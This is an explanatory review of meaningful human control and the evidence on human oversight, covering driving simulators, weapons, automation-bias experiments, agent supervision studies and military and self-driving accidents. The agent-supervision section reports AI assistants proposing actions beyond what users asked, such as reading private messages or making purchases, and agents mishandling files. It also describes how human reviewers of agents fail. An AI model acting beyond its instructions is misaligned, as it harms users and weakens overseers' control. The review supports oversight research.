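**Links between human decisions and machine actions.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should be able to trace any outcome to the decisions behind it. For the crash, they should be able to use the records to trace the missed markings to whoever decided to release the car without testing it in roadworks. The group admits that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which requires somebody to have the right understanding but doesn't require a written trail.

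### Attempts to measure control

Researchers have tried several ways to test whether a real system meets these standards. Calvert describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. It covers only tracing, so a car could score well and still fail to respond to the right reasons. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions in a 2025 interview study of 103 Tesla users. They found gaps between what users expected and what the cars did, and users did not consistently follow the prescribed procedures. Their method shows where control breaks down but does not produce a score.

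*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers did with how much control they felt they had. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from Delft's students and researchers, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of country road nine times, once by hand and eight times with automation. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, so drivers could only steer, and they had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. On every automated run, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened.

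The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the automation yields when the driver pushes hard enough, and starts to resume steering after the driver has eased off for more than a second. After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, about matters such as whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. Five came from the four properties. The researchers left out the moral operating domain because it was the same for both kinds of steering.

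With shared control, drivers reacted faster, intervened more often, used less force and kept a greater margin from a collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, though this comparison was exploratory. But their behaviour predicted little of what they reported. The researchers tested 15 expected links between the two and confirmed one, that the harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. For another link, they found the opposite of what they expected, as slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control.

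Chance alone would produce about one apparent link in every 20 tests. The steering result (p = 0.001) survives a strict correction for the 15 tests, but the reaction-time result (p = 0.014) does not. The steering result also suggests that a maker might be able to create a feeling of being understood just by adjusting the resistance of the wheel, without the system understanding anything about the driver. The automation followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone.

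Participants felt quite responsible under both kinds of steering. The researchers had told them to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues think this instruction was enough to make them accept the role. Drivers may therefore accept responsibility even for failures they cannot prevent, which would break the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

The sample was small and fairly uniform, nobody was in real danger, and complicated ideas such as responsibility were each measured with a single question. The experiment also studied only drivers, not makers or regulators, and did not test whether investigators could trace a crash to a human decision. Above all, people can feel in control when they are not. The researchers nevertheless suggest that makers could use such experiments as evidence when they seek type approval, which is official permission to sell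 a model of vehicle. Regulators could respond to poor results by requesting a new design or requiring more training. But the experiment confirmed only one of 15 expected links, so these measures are not yet a sound basis for approving a car.

Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. Calvert complains that interpretations of meaningful human control have multiplied and are diverging. Liu and Xu describe the concept as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory people can act on.

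### Weapons with no operator at the moment of attack

On weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account falls between the two sides of the treaty debate. They agreed with critics such as Asaro that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that the law of war requires, so a robot that attacked unsupervised in a changing, unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. But they did not accept that somebody must always decide shortly before each attack. In their view, a future weapon could be under meaningful human control without an operator if it met both conditions and its users limited it to suitable operations.

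They are also wary of relying on existing military procedures. Before a launch, a commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how vulnerable it is to tampering, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Making her responsible for these judgements does not give her the knowledge to make them. If the twenty anti-tank munitions in the earlier example cannot recognise a surrendering crew, they do not respond to their commander's reason for sparing that crew.

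If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon still meets both conditions for control, because it responds to her wrongful reasons and she understands what she is doing. They do not regard control as a guarantee of good conduct, and her guilt would be clear. But if a treaty required only control in their sense, civilians would still need the protection of the existing rules.

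### Which kind of reason counts

Herman Veluwenkamp, another of the 13 researchers behind the four properties, asked in 2022 what kind of reason a machine should track. A *motivating* reason is the consideration a person acts on, while a *normative* reason is one that actually counts for or against the action. If the driver wants to be home by eight and wrongly believes that the road ahead is clear, she has a motivating reason to keep her speed, but the roadworks give her a normative reason to slow down. A car that tracked only her motivating reasons would make the same mistake and keep its speed.

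Veluwenkamp argued that the account needs normative reasons, because guidance control requires them. An addict's behaviour responds to his cravings, but he lacks control because he cannot act on his good reasons to stop.

This makes it hard to assign responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all good reasons are good reasons for everyone. If braking would save a life, that is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the transport minister alike. A car that brakes responds to a reason all three share, so tracking cannot show which of them was in control. Supporters could reject such moral theories, but many people hold them. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of guidance control. Veluwenkamp preferred to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking to ensure that the machine responds to the right reasons.

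In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer another reply, based on people's roles. Their example is an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students. The head would object, because supervising students is part of her job. They propose that she set out her purposes, limits and priorities in advance, and say when the agent must consult her. She would then inspect its record and revise these instructions. The reasons the agent tracks are hers because they come with her role, even if their ultimate moral basis applies to everyone.

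This works well when one person clearly delegates a task. Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the account to cases where somebody has such a role. It helps less with the car, because the driver and the engineer both have roles that give them reasons to avoid the barrier. When the car brakes, it responds to both sets of reasons, and only tracing can show what each person knew and was supposed to do. Veluwenkamp's solution therefore seems better for machines with many makers and users.

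### Whether control is too easy to claim

A large company could perhaps satisfy the tracing condition by naming one well-informed engineer, even if no driver understood its cars. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account as requiring only that some of the many people involved meet both conditions. The paper's own version of the account, which covers scientists who use machine learning, treats control as a matter of degree.

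Defenders reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that their conditions are necessary, and expect tracing to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. Naming someone on an organisation chart would therefore not be enough. The four properties close more of the loophole. Under them, an engineer's knowledge cannot justify making the driver responsible for something she could not prevent, because it does not give her more time to react.

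The danger is greater when people exercise control mainly by giving instructions in advance, since they may mistake the instructions for control. Baum and colleagues list this illusion among the objections to their proposal. They insist that technical safeguards must make the AI agent responsive to the instructions, which otherwise amount to "articulated intent without operative anticipatory oversight". This condition is sensible, but somebody other than the company would have to check that it is met, because a company assessing its own system has an interest in finding that it is under control.

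### Conflicts between people's reasons

People can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular car meets it. Suppose a maker programs its cars to drive slightly above the speed limit because most drivers do. Other motorists may find the cars easier to predict, but the maker has replaced the legislature's judgement with its own. The scale from near to distant reasons does not resolve a conflict between two distant reasons, such as shorter journeys for commuters and safer streets for children.

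Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such disagreements will remain, because deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest using interviews and workshops to find out what matters to the people concerned, and say designers should state the resulting moral limits openly. A theory of control can reasonably leave these choices to politics, but a regulator who has to approve the car needs a decision, and two regulators could apply the same theory and reach opposite results.

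The people at greatest risk may have the least say. The original account requires a system to track the reasons of those who design and deploy it, including legislators. A pedestrian belongs to neither group, so her interest in crossing the road safely counts only if the law protects it or the maker takes it into account. Civilians near a military target are in an even weaker position, because they usually have no vote in the country that launches the weapon.

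## The case that human oversight fails, and the experiments that test it

All the positions so far rely on a person, such as a commander, recruiter or driver, to notice when a machine is wrong and act on it. Sceptics of human oversight accept that reviewers catch some errors. But they think reviewers miss so many, and overrule the machine so often when it is right, that no law should rely on them without evidence that they do the job well enough.

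### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how public bodies should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

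Green thinks all three approaches fail. A public body can get around the first by having an official sign whatever the machine decides. Many of the most disputed systems, such as those that score defendants for judges, already leave the final decision to a person. The second approach relies on officials to know when the machine is wrong. But police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake and detain defendants whom the software recommends releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As for the third approach, none of the documents defines "meaningful". Green argues that its usual ingredients, such as the power to override and an explanation of the result, either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

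The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about the police. When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so it is difficult to tell when judges were wrong to depart from the software.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make people more willing to accept bad systems. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does raises the same worries about error that led the court to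 insist on discretion. These cases show how people use oversight to defend a system, but showing that governments would otherwise have rejected it would take a comparison of places with and without such rules.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than leaving algorithms to decide alone. An agency would have to justify a system before using it. Some uses, including facial recognition by the police, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm could decide largely by itself. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision calls for judgement about an individual, people should decide without it. In intermediate cases, they should use it only if experiments show that it helps them.

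The agency would run these experiments first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the system, and would keep monitoring the officials' overrides afterwards. It would also have to publish its reasons and get approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. Green's scheme reverses the burden of proof, since oversight would count as ineffective until somebody showed that it worked. The approval stage looks like its weak point, because councillors with a full agenda might approve a long technical report as readily as busy officials approve a computer's recommendations.

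### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Whether oversight works depends on what the person is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine jobs that a law might give to a human in the loop:

- correct the system's errors and biases
- take over or stop the system when it fails
- give reasons that make a decision legitimate
- protect the dignity of the people it affects
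- bear the blame or the legal liability
- stand in for human values, or simply show that somebody has done something
- slow the process down
- keep a human in work
- connect the system with its users

One person may be unable to do several of these jobs well. Somebody who is there to slow a system down may not be the right person to restart it in a crisis. Correcting errors takes time, information and skill, but somebody can bear the blame for harm without being able to prevent it. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole combination of people and machine, "rather than carelessly placing a human in the loop".

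Most experiments on oversight test only the first job, correcting errors.

### Missed events and false prompts in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, the experiment had eighty students each fly eight short flights on a simple simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on the map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red.

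Half of the students also had a computer that told them when to press. The researchers explained that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the computer gave no prompt for six that needed a response. On another six occasions, it gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong.

Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65 per cent of its false prompts. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underestimated the computer's accuracy, since they thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent.

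The students with the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The computer prevented about eleven errors on the events it handled properly and caused about six on the rest. Sceptics often cite these results, which support the claim that people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes, but not the conclusion that they would be better off without the machine.

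Airline pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who had little at stake and used a simple simulator. According to Aviation Today, almost every pilot in a more realistic simulation shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

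### Knee scans

Doctors who use AI to read scans also become more accurate but make new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in knee MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without AI to 96.4 per cent with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal duty of oversight, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors.

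In every 1,000 diagnoses, the clinicians made about 128 errors alone and 36 with AI, and automation bias caused about 16 of those 36. The AI prevented many more errors than it caused. But a hospital that counted on its doctors to catch the AI's errors would be relying on them where they performed worst. Accuracy may have improved mostly because the AI corrected the clinicians, so the improvement doesn't show that they corrected the AI.

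### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries made a military decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

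In the original survey, how people relied on the AI depended on what they knew about it. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident.

To compare the cadets with similar members of the public, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They compared the two groups on the easier rounds, in which respondents could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, the public changed a correct answer to match it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they believed the source had been extensively tested, while the young people from the public hardly distinguished between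 tested and untested sources.

This is encouraging for armed forces that train their officers to use AI, but it does not prove that training made the difference. Cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Nobody was in danger, and the design could not test whether people overlook what an AI fails to flag. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds but, judging by the totals, this figure seems to include rounds in which respondents had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

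### When review makes decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved the results when people alone were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI alone was better.

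This is a demanding comparison, since a team can fail it by doing worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone. That matters if the realistic alternative is a person working without AI. The experiments also predate today's AI models. If the pattern still holds, human review for accuracy will become harder to justify as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

A competent reviewer can make a machine's decisions worse. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, accepts 95 per cent of the 960 good ones, and mistakenly rejects the other 48. More than two thirds of the reviewer's rejections are therefore mistakes. Together with the 20 errors the reviewer missed, they raise the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 68.

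This review prevents 20 wrong approvals and causes 48 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 48 ÷ 20 = 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, even before counting the reviewer's pay. If the machine clears scans as free of cancer, review is well worth having, because a wrong approval sends a sick patient home, while a wrong rejection might mean another scan for a healthy one. If the machine approves refunds of 20 euros, a wrong approval costs the shop 20 euros and a wrong rejection may lose it a customer, so the shop probably shouldn't have someone review the decisions.

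The general rule is that review pays when

cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of a wrong rejection > (1 − e) × f ÷ (e × c)

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects. If engineers improve the machine so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer catches 5 errors and rejects about 50 good recommendations. The threshold rises from 2.4 to 9.9. Better machines therefore weaken the case for checking everything, unless the remaining errors are especially serious.

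Checking only doubtful cases can work much better. Suppose the original machine marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and 24 of its 40 errors are among them. The reviewer catches 12 errors and wrongly rejects about 4 good recommendations, so review does more good than harm even if a wrong approval is only a third as harmful as a wrong rejection. But the other 16 errors go through unchecked because the machine didn't mark them as uncertain.

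### Supervising AI agents in 2026

Many people now supervise AI *agents*, which take a series of actions to complete a task such as writing software or booking a trip. The supervisor has to judge whole pieces of work instead of single recommendations, and the work usually looks finished.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

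Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to how many errors programmers would catch in their own work.

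People who are not programmers supervise agents too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 Americans from outside the software industry a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked about 60 per cent of these seven.

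A second group decided only about actions that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, had flagged as needing approval. The model flagged all seven excessive actions and three of the eleven that the user's requests required. Participants approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also the three required actions.

Some approvals were reasonable, though. The excessive action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Users are entitled to let an assistant do more than they first asked, and nobody in the simulation risked real money or privacy. The results show how rarely people stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but not how often they regret allowing it.

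Reports from real use suggest that many people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review contributed to 105 of these incidents, and in 80 of those the user had turned on a mode that approves every action automatically. Such users accept the risk because they can otherwise face hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31 cases the prompt did not tell the user what the action would do. Incident reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented harm, so they cannot show how often review fails.

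Users who approve many actions automatically can still be supervising their AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching for problems instead of approving each action individually.

Over the longer term, supervisors may lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on earlier research about automation and AI to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Programmers who no longer write code become worse at judging it, and newcomers may never learn how. Developers also use people's approvals to train models, so careless approval could teach an agent that bad work is acceptable. Single-session experiments, like those on coding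 and the simulated assistant, cannot show whether supervisors' skills decline over time.

### What the tested remedies achieved

The AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment, with 144 students, that tested whether awareness is enough to prevent it. Students who had learned about the bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.6 out of 6 false prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the training had no effect on how many events they missed. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying "Verify" beside each one.

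Pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, so adding a second person did not help either. This raises doubts about the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. It does not test the rule directly, because the Act requires two separate checks, while the students shared one display and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Independent checks may work better if each person decides before learning the other's answer.

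According to Green, several studies found that explaining how an algorithm reached its result does not help people use it well, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. These studies predate current AI, but they cast doubt on laws that rely on explanations to make oversight effective. The choice of which results to show people may matter more than the amount of explanation. In a hiring study described by BrainFacts, people did better with separate ratings of each candidate's qualities than with one overall score. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

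A more promising method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Respondents in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The drawback is that answering first uses up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

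It is less clear that forcing people to wait would work, since they might wait and then approve the work without checking it. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect also takes time, so the extra minutes may be a result of finding it as well as a cause.

Managers can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert, as the EDPS recommends. The coding experiment came close to testing this, because some participants met an obvious failure before a hidden one. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert. But the pattern rests on 18 people, and overall those who had already seen an obvious failure did no better than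 those who hadn't. Dissanayake and colleagues also showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Every participant received this feedback, so the rise may instead be due to practice.

A third group of users in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. Only a "never" rule blocks actions without the user's attention, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. They blocked only 40 per cent of all excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the users who reviewed every action individually.

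In the knee study, researchers improved the AI rather than the reviewers, examining its errors and adjusting it so that it had fewer opportunities to mislead clinicians. Such repairs depend on someone finding the errors first. In a study of computer alerts in health care, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

### The defenders' reply

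Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and still reject the sceptics' conclusion. The number of errors caught measures performance in only one of the nine jobs. A person who loses a benefit may also want somebody to explain the decision, listen to a reply and take responsibility for the answer. That hearing may make the decision more legitimate even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

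Appeals also give reviewers information that routine checking does not, because applicants know facts that are missing from the file and have a reason to point them out. An official who reads 1,800 rejections has to find the mistakes unaided, but an applicant who complains may say which year of employment the software left out. So the low catch rates in the experiments may not apply to appeals. Green answers that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm has often happened by the time they succeed. This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but it does not justify abolishing them.

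Oversight can also help an organisation learn. If officials record why they overrule a system, their reasons may reveal a fault that affects thousands of other cases. Even a reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors could then be worth employing, provided someone reads the records and fixes the system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors, as Green acknowledges.

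Some oversight happens before there is anything to review. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides watching the agents and checking their finished work, the developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with them. An experiment that only counts the errors people find in a finished product misses this earlier oversight. However, the interviews don't measure how many errors it prevents.

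The sceptics' best answer is that a law should specify which of these jobs human oversight is meant to do. If a government promises that officials will catch errors, evidence that they give claimants a respectful hearing does not show that they catch errors. If the purpose is a fair hearing, the law should guarantee time for one instead of requiring a signature on every file.

### A field trial that could settle the dispute

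Testing the factual part of the disagreement requires a trial with real decisions, ordinary workloads and staff who do the job every day. A benefits agency that uses software to recommend whether to pay each claim could randomly assign its offices to three groups. Officials in the first group would decide without the software. Those in the second would see its recommendation, as they normally would. Those in the third would record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and would receive regular feedback on errors.

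The software would recommend a decision on every claim in all three groups, even where officials could not see the recommendation. Researchers could then work out how the software would have performed alone without using it to refuse anybody's benefits. A panel of experts would reassess a random sample of claims with full information, but without knowing what the software had recommended or the official had decided. Agencies rarely have such an independent standard, so they usually cannot tell whether an official was right to override the software.

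The sample would have to be large because errors are uncommon. If 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reassessing 5,000 claims would turn up about 200 wrong recommendations. That is enough to estimate a catch rate of 50 per cent to within about 7 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if results differ between offices. Before seeing any results, the agency and claimants' representatives would agree how many wrong refusals are as bad as one wrong payment. Otherwise each side could later choose the figure that suited it.

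The trial should last at least a year and include occasional weeks when the officials work without the software, so that researchers can find out whether the officials' skills have declined. Researchers should also count successful appeals, ask claimants whether they understood the decision, and record every fault that officials' overrides helped to fix. These results would test the defenders' claims about appeal and learning.

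If ordinary review prevented enough serious errors to justify its own mistakes and expense, Green's first objection would fail for that system. If only the third group did so, the law should require officials to make an independent decision first and receive feedback, not just have the power to override the software. If neither group did, the agency would have to improve the software, stop using it or defend the officials' role on other grounds. No result could show whether people are entitled to a human decision even when it is less accurate, because that is a question of principle.

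Armed forces could run similar trials in exercises, with simulated civilians and planted recognition errors. They cannot randomly assign real attacks to different kinds of supervision, so evidence about control in combat must come largely from investigations of particular strikes and accidents.

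## What happened in accidents and strikes where a person was nominally in charge

Armed forces and safety agencies have investigated several cases in which a machine contributed to deaths even though a person had the authority to prevent them. These cases show how supervisors behave when they are frightened, bored or under orders, which experiments can rarely do. The evidence is uneven. Official inquiries cover an American warship, the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq and a self-driving test car. Most public information about Israel's target lists comes from anonymous officers, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on the school in Iran.

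### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, and the captain decided whether to fire.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed through a civilian air corridor. But soon after take-off, a sailor picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The sailor had to adjust his equipment's range by hand because it did not follow moving aircraft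 automatically.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He was then fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, because his crew had detected none of the electronic emissions that would have supported the report that it was an F-14. A petty officer then reported, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats repeated this as fact, although a readout in front of him showed the aircraft climbing. That officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

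Crist thought the most likely explanation for the false reports was "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress misread evidence to fit a story they already believe. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another source of confusion, the way the computer numbered its tracks. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

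The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers relied on his officers to read the smaller displays. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it, and found no culpable conduct on the ship. Crowe doubted that the reports of a descent were decisive, whereas Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Both men were judging their own forces, and Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

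The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing and had none of a fighter's emissions, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. The Aegis data would have supported his judgment, but he assumed that the system gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he said nothing.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

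Crews could run Patriot in a semi-automatic or automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated it largely automatically and that the army had trained them to trust Patriot's software. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Crews saw these classifications on a screen and had few ways to check them. According to a CBS report quoted in The Register (2004), some of the missiles on the screens did not exist and others were friendly aircraft, so operators wondered what was real.

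A British military inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The aircraft had not answered their electronic request to identify itself, and the battery was cut off from much of the information available to other units. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the F/A-18 was lost after an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution against an apparent missile. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone having decided to shoot.

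The Defense Science Board blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor data sharing, and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired only nine missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A system that rarely misidentifies aircraft can therefore still raise alarms that its crew should not trust.

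Training had made the problem worse. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and their skill at tracking other aircraft had "atrophied".

MIT physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews had no reason to fire at any aircraft, because Iraq's air force was grounded. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough to protect the two planes, because the software had labelled both as missiles.

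The Board wanted operators to have more control. That could slow the response, and one Iraqi missile's flight time was three to four minutes, according to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18 per cent) were friendly fire.

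### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds using the car's records and video from a camera facing the driver's seat.

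The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions with each switch. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its developers had not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking suddenly for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

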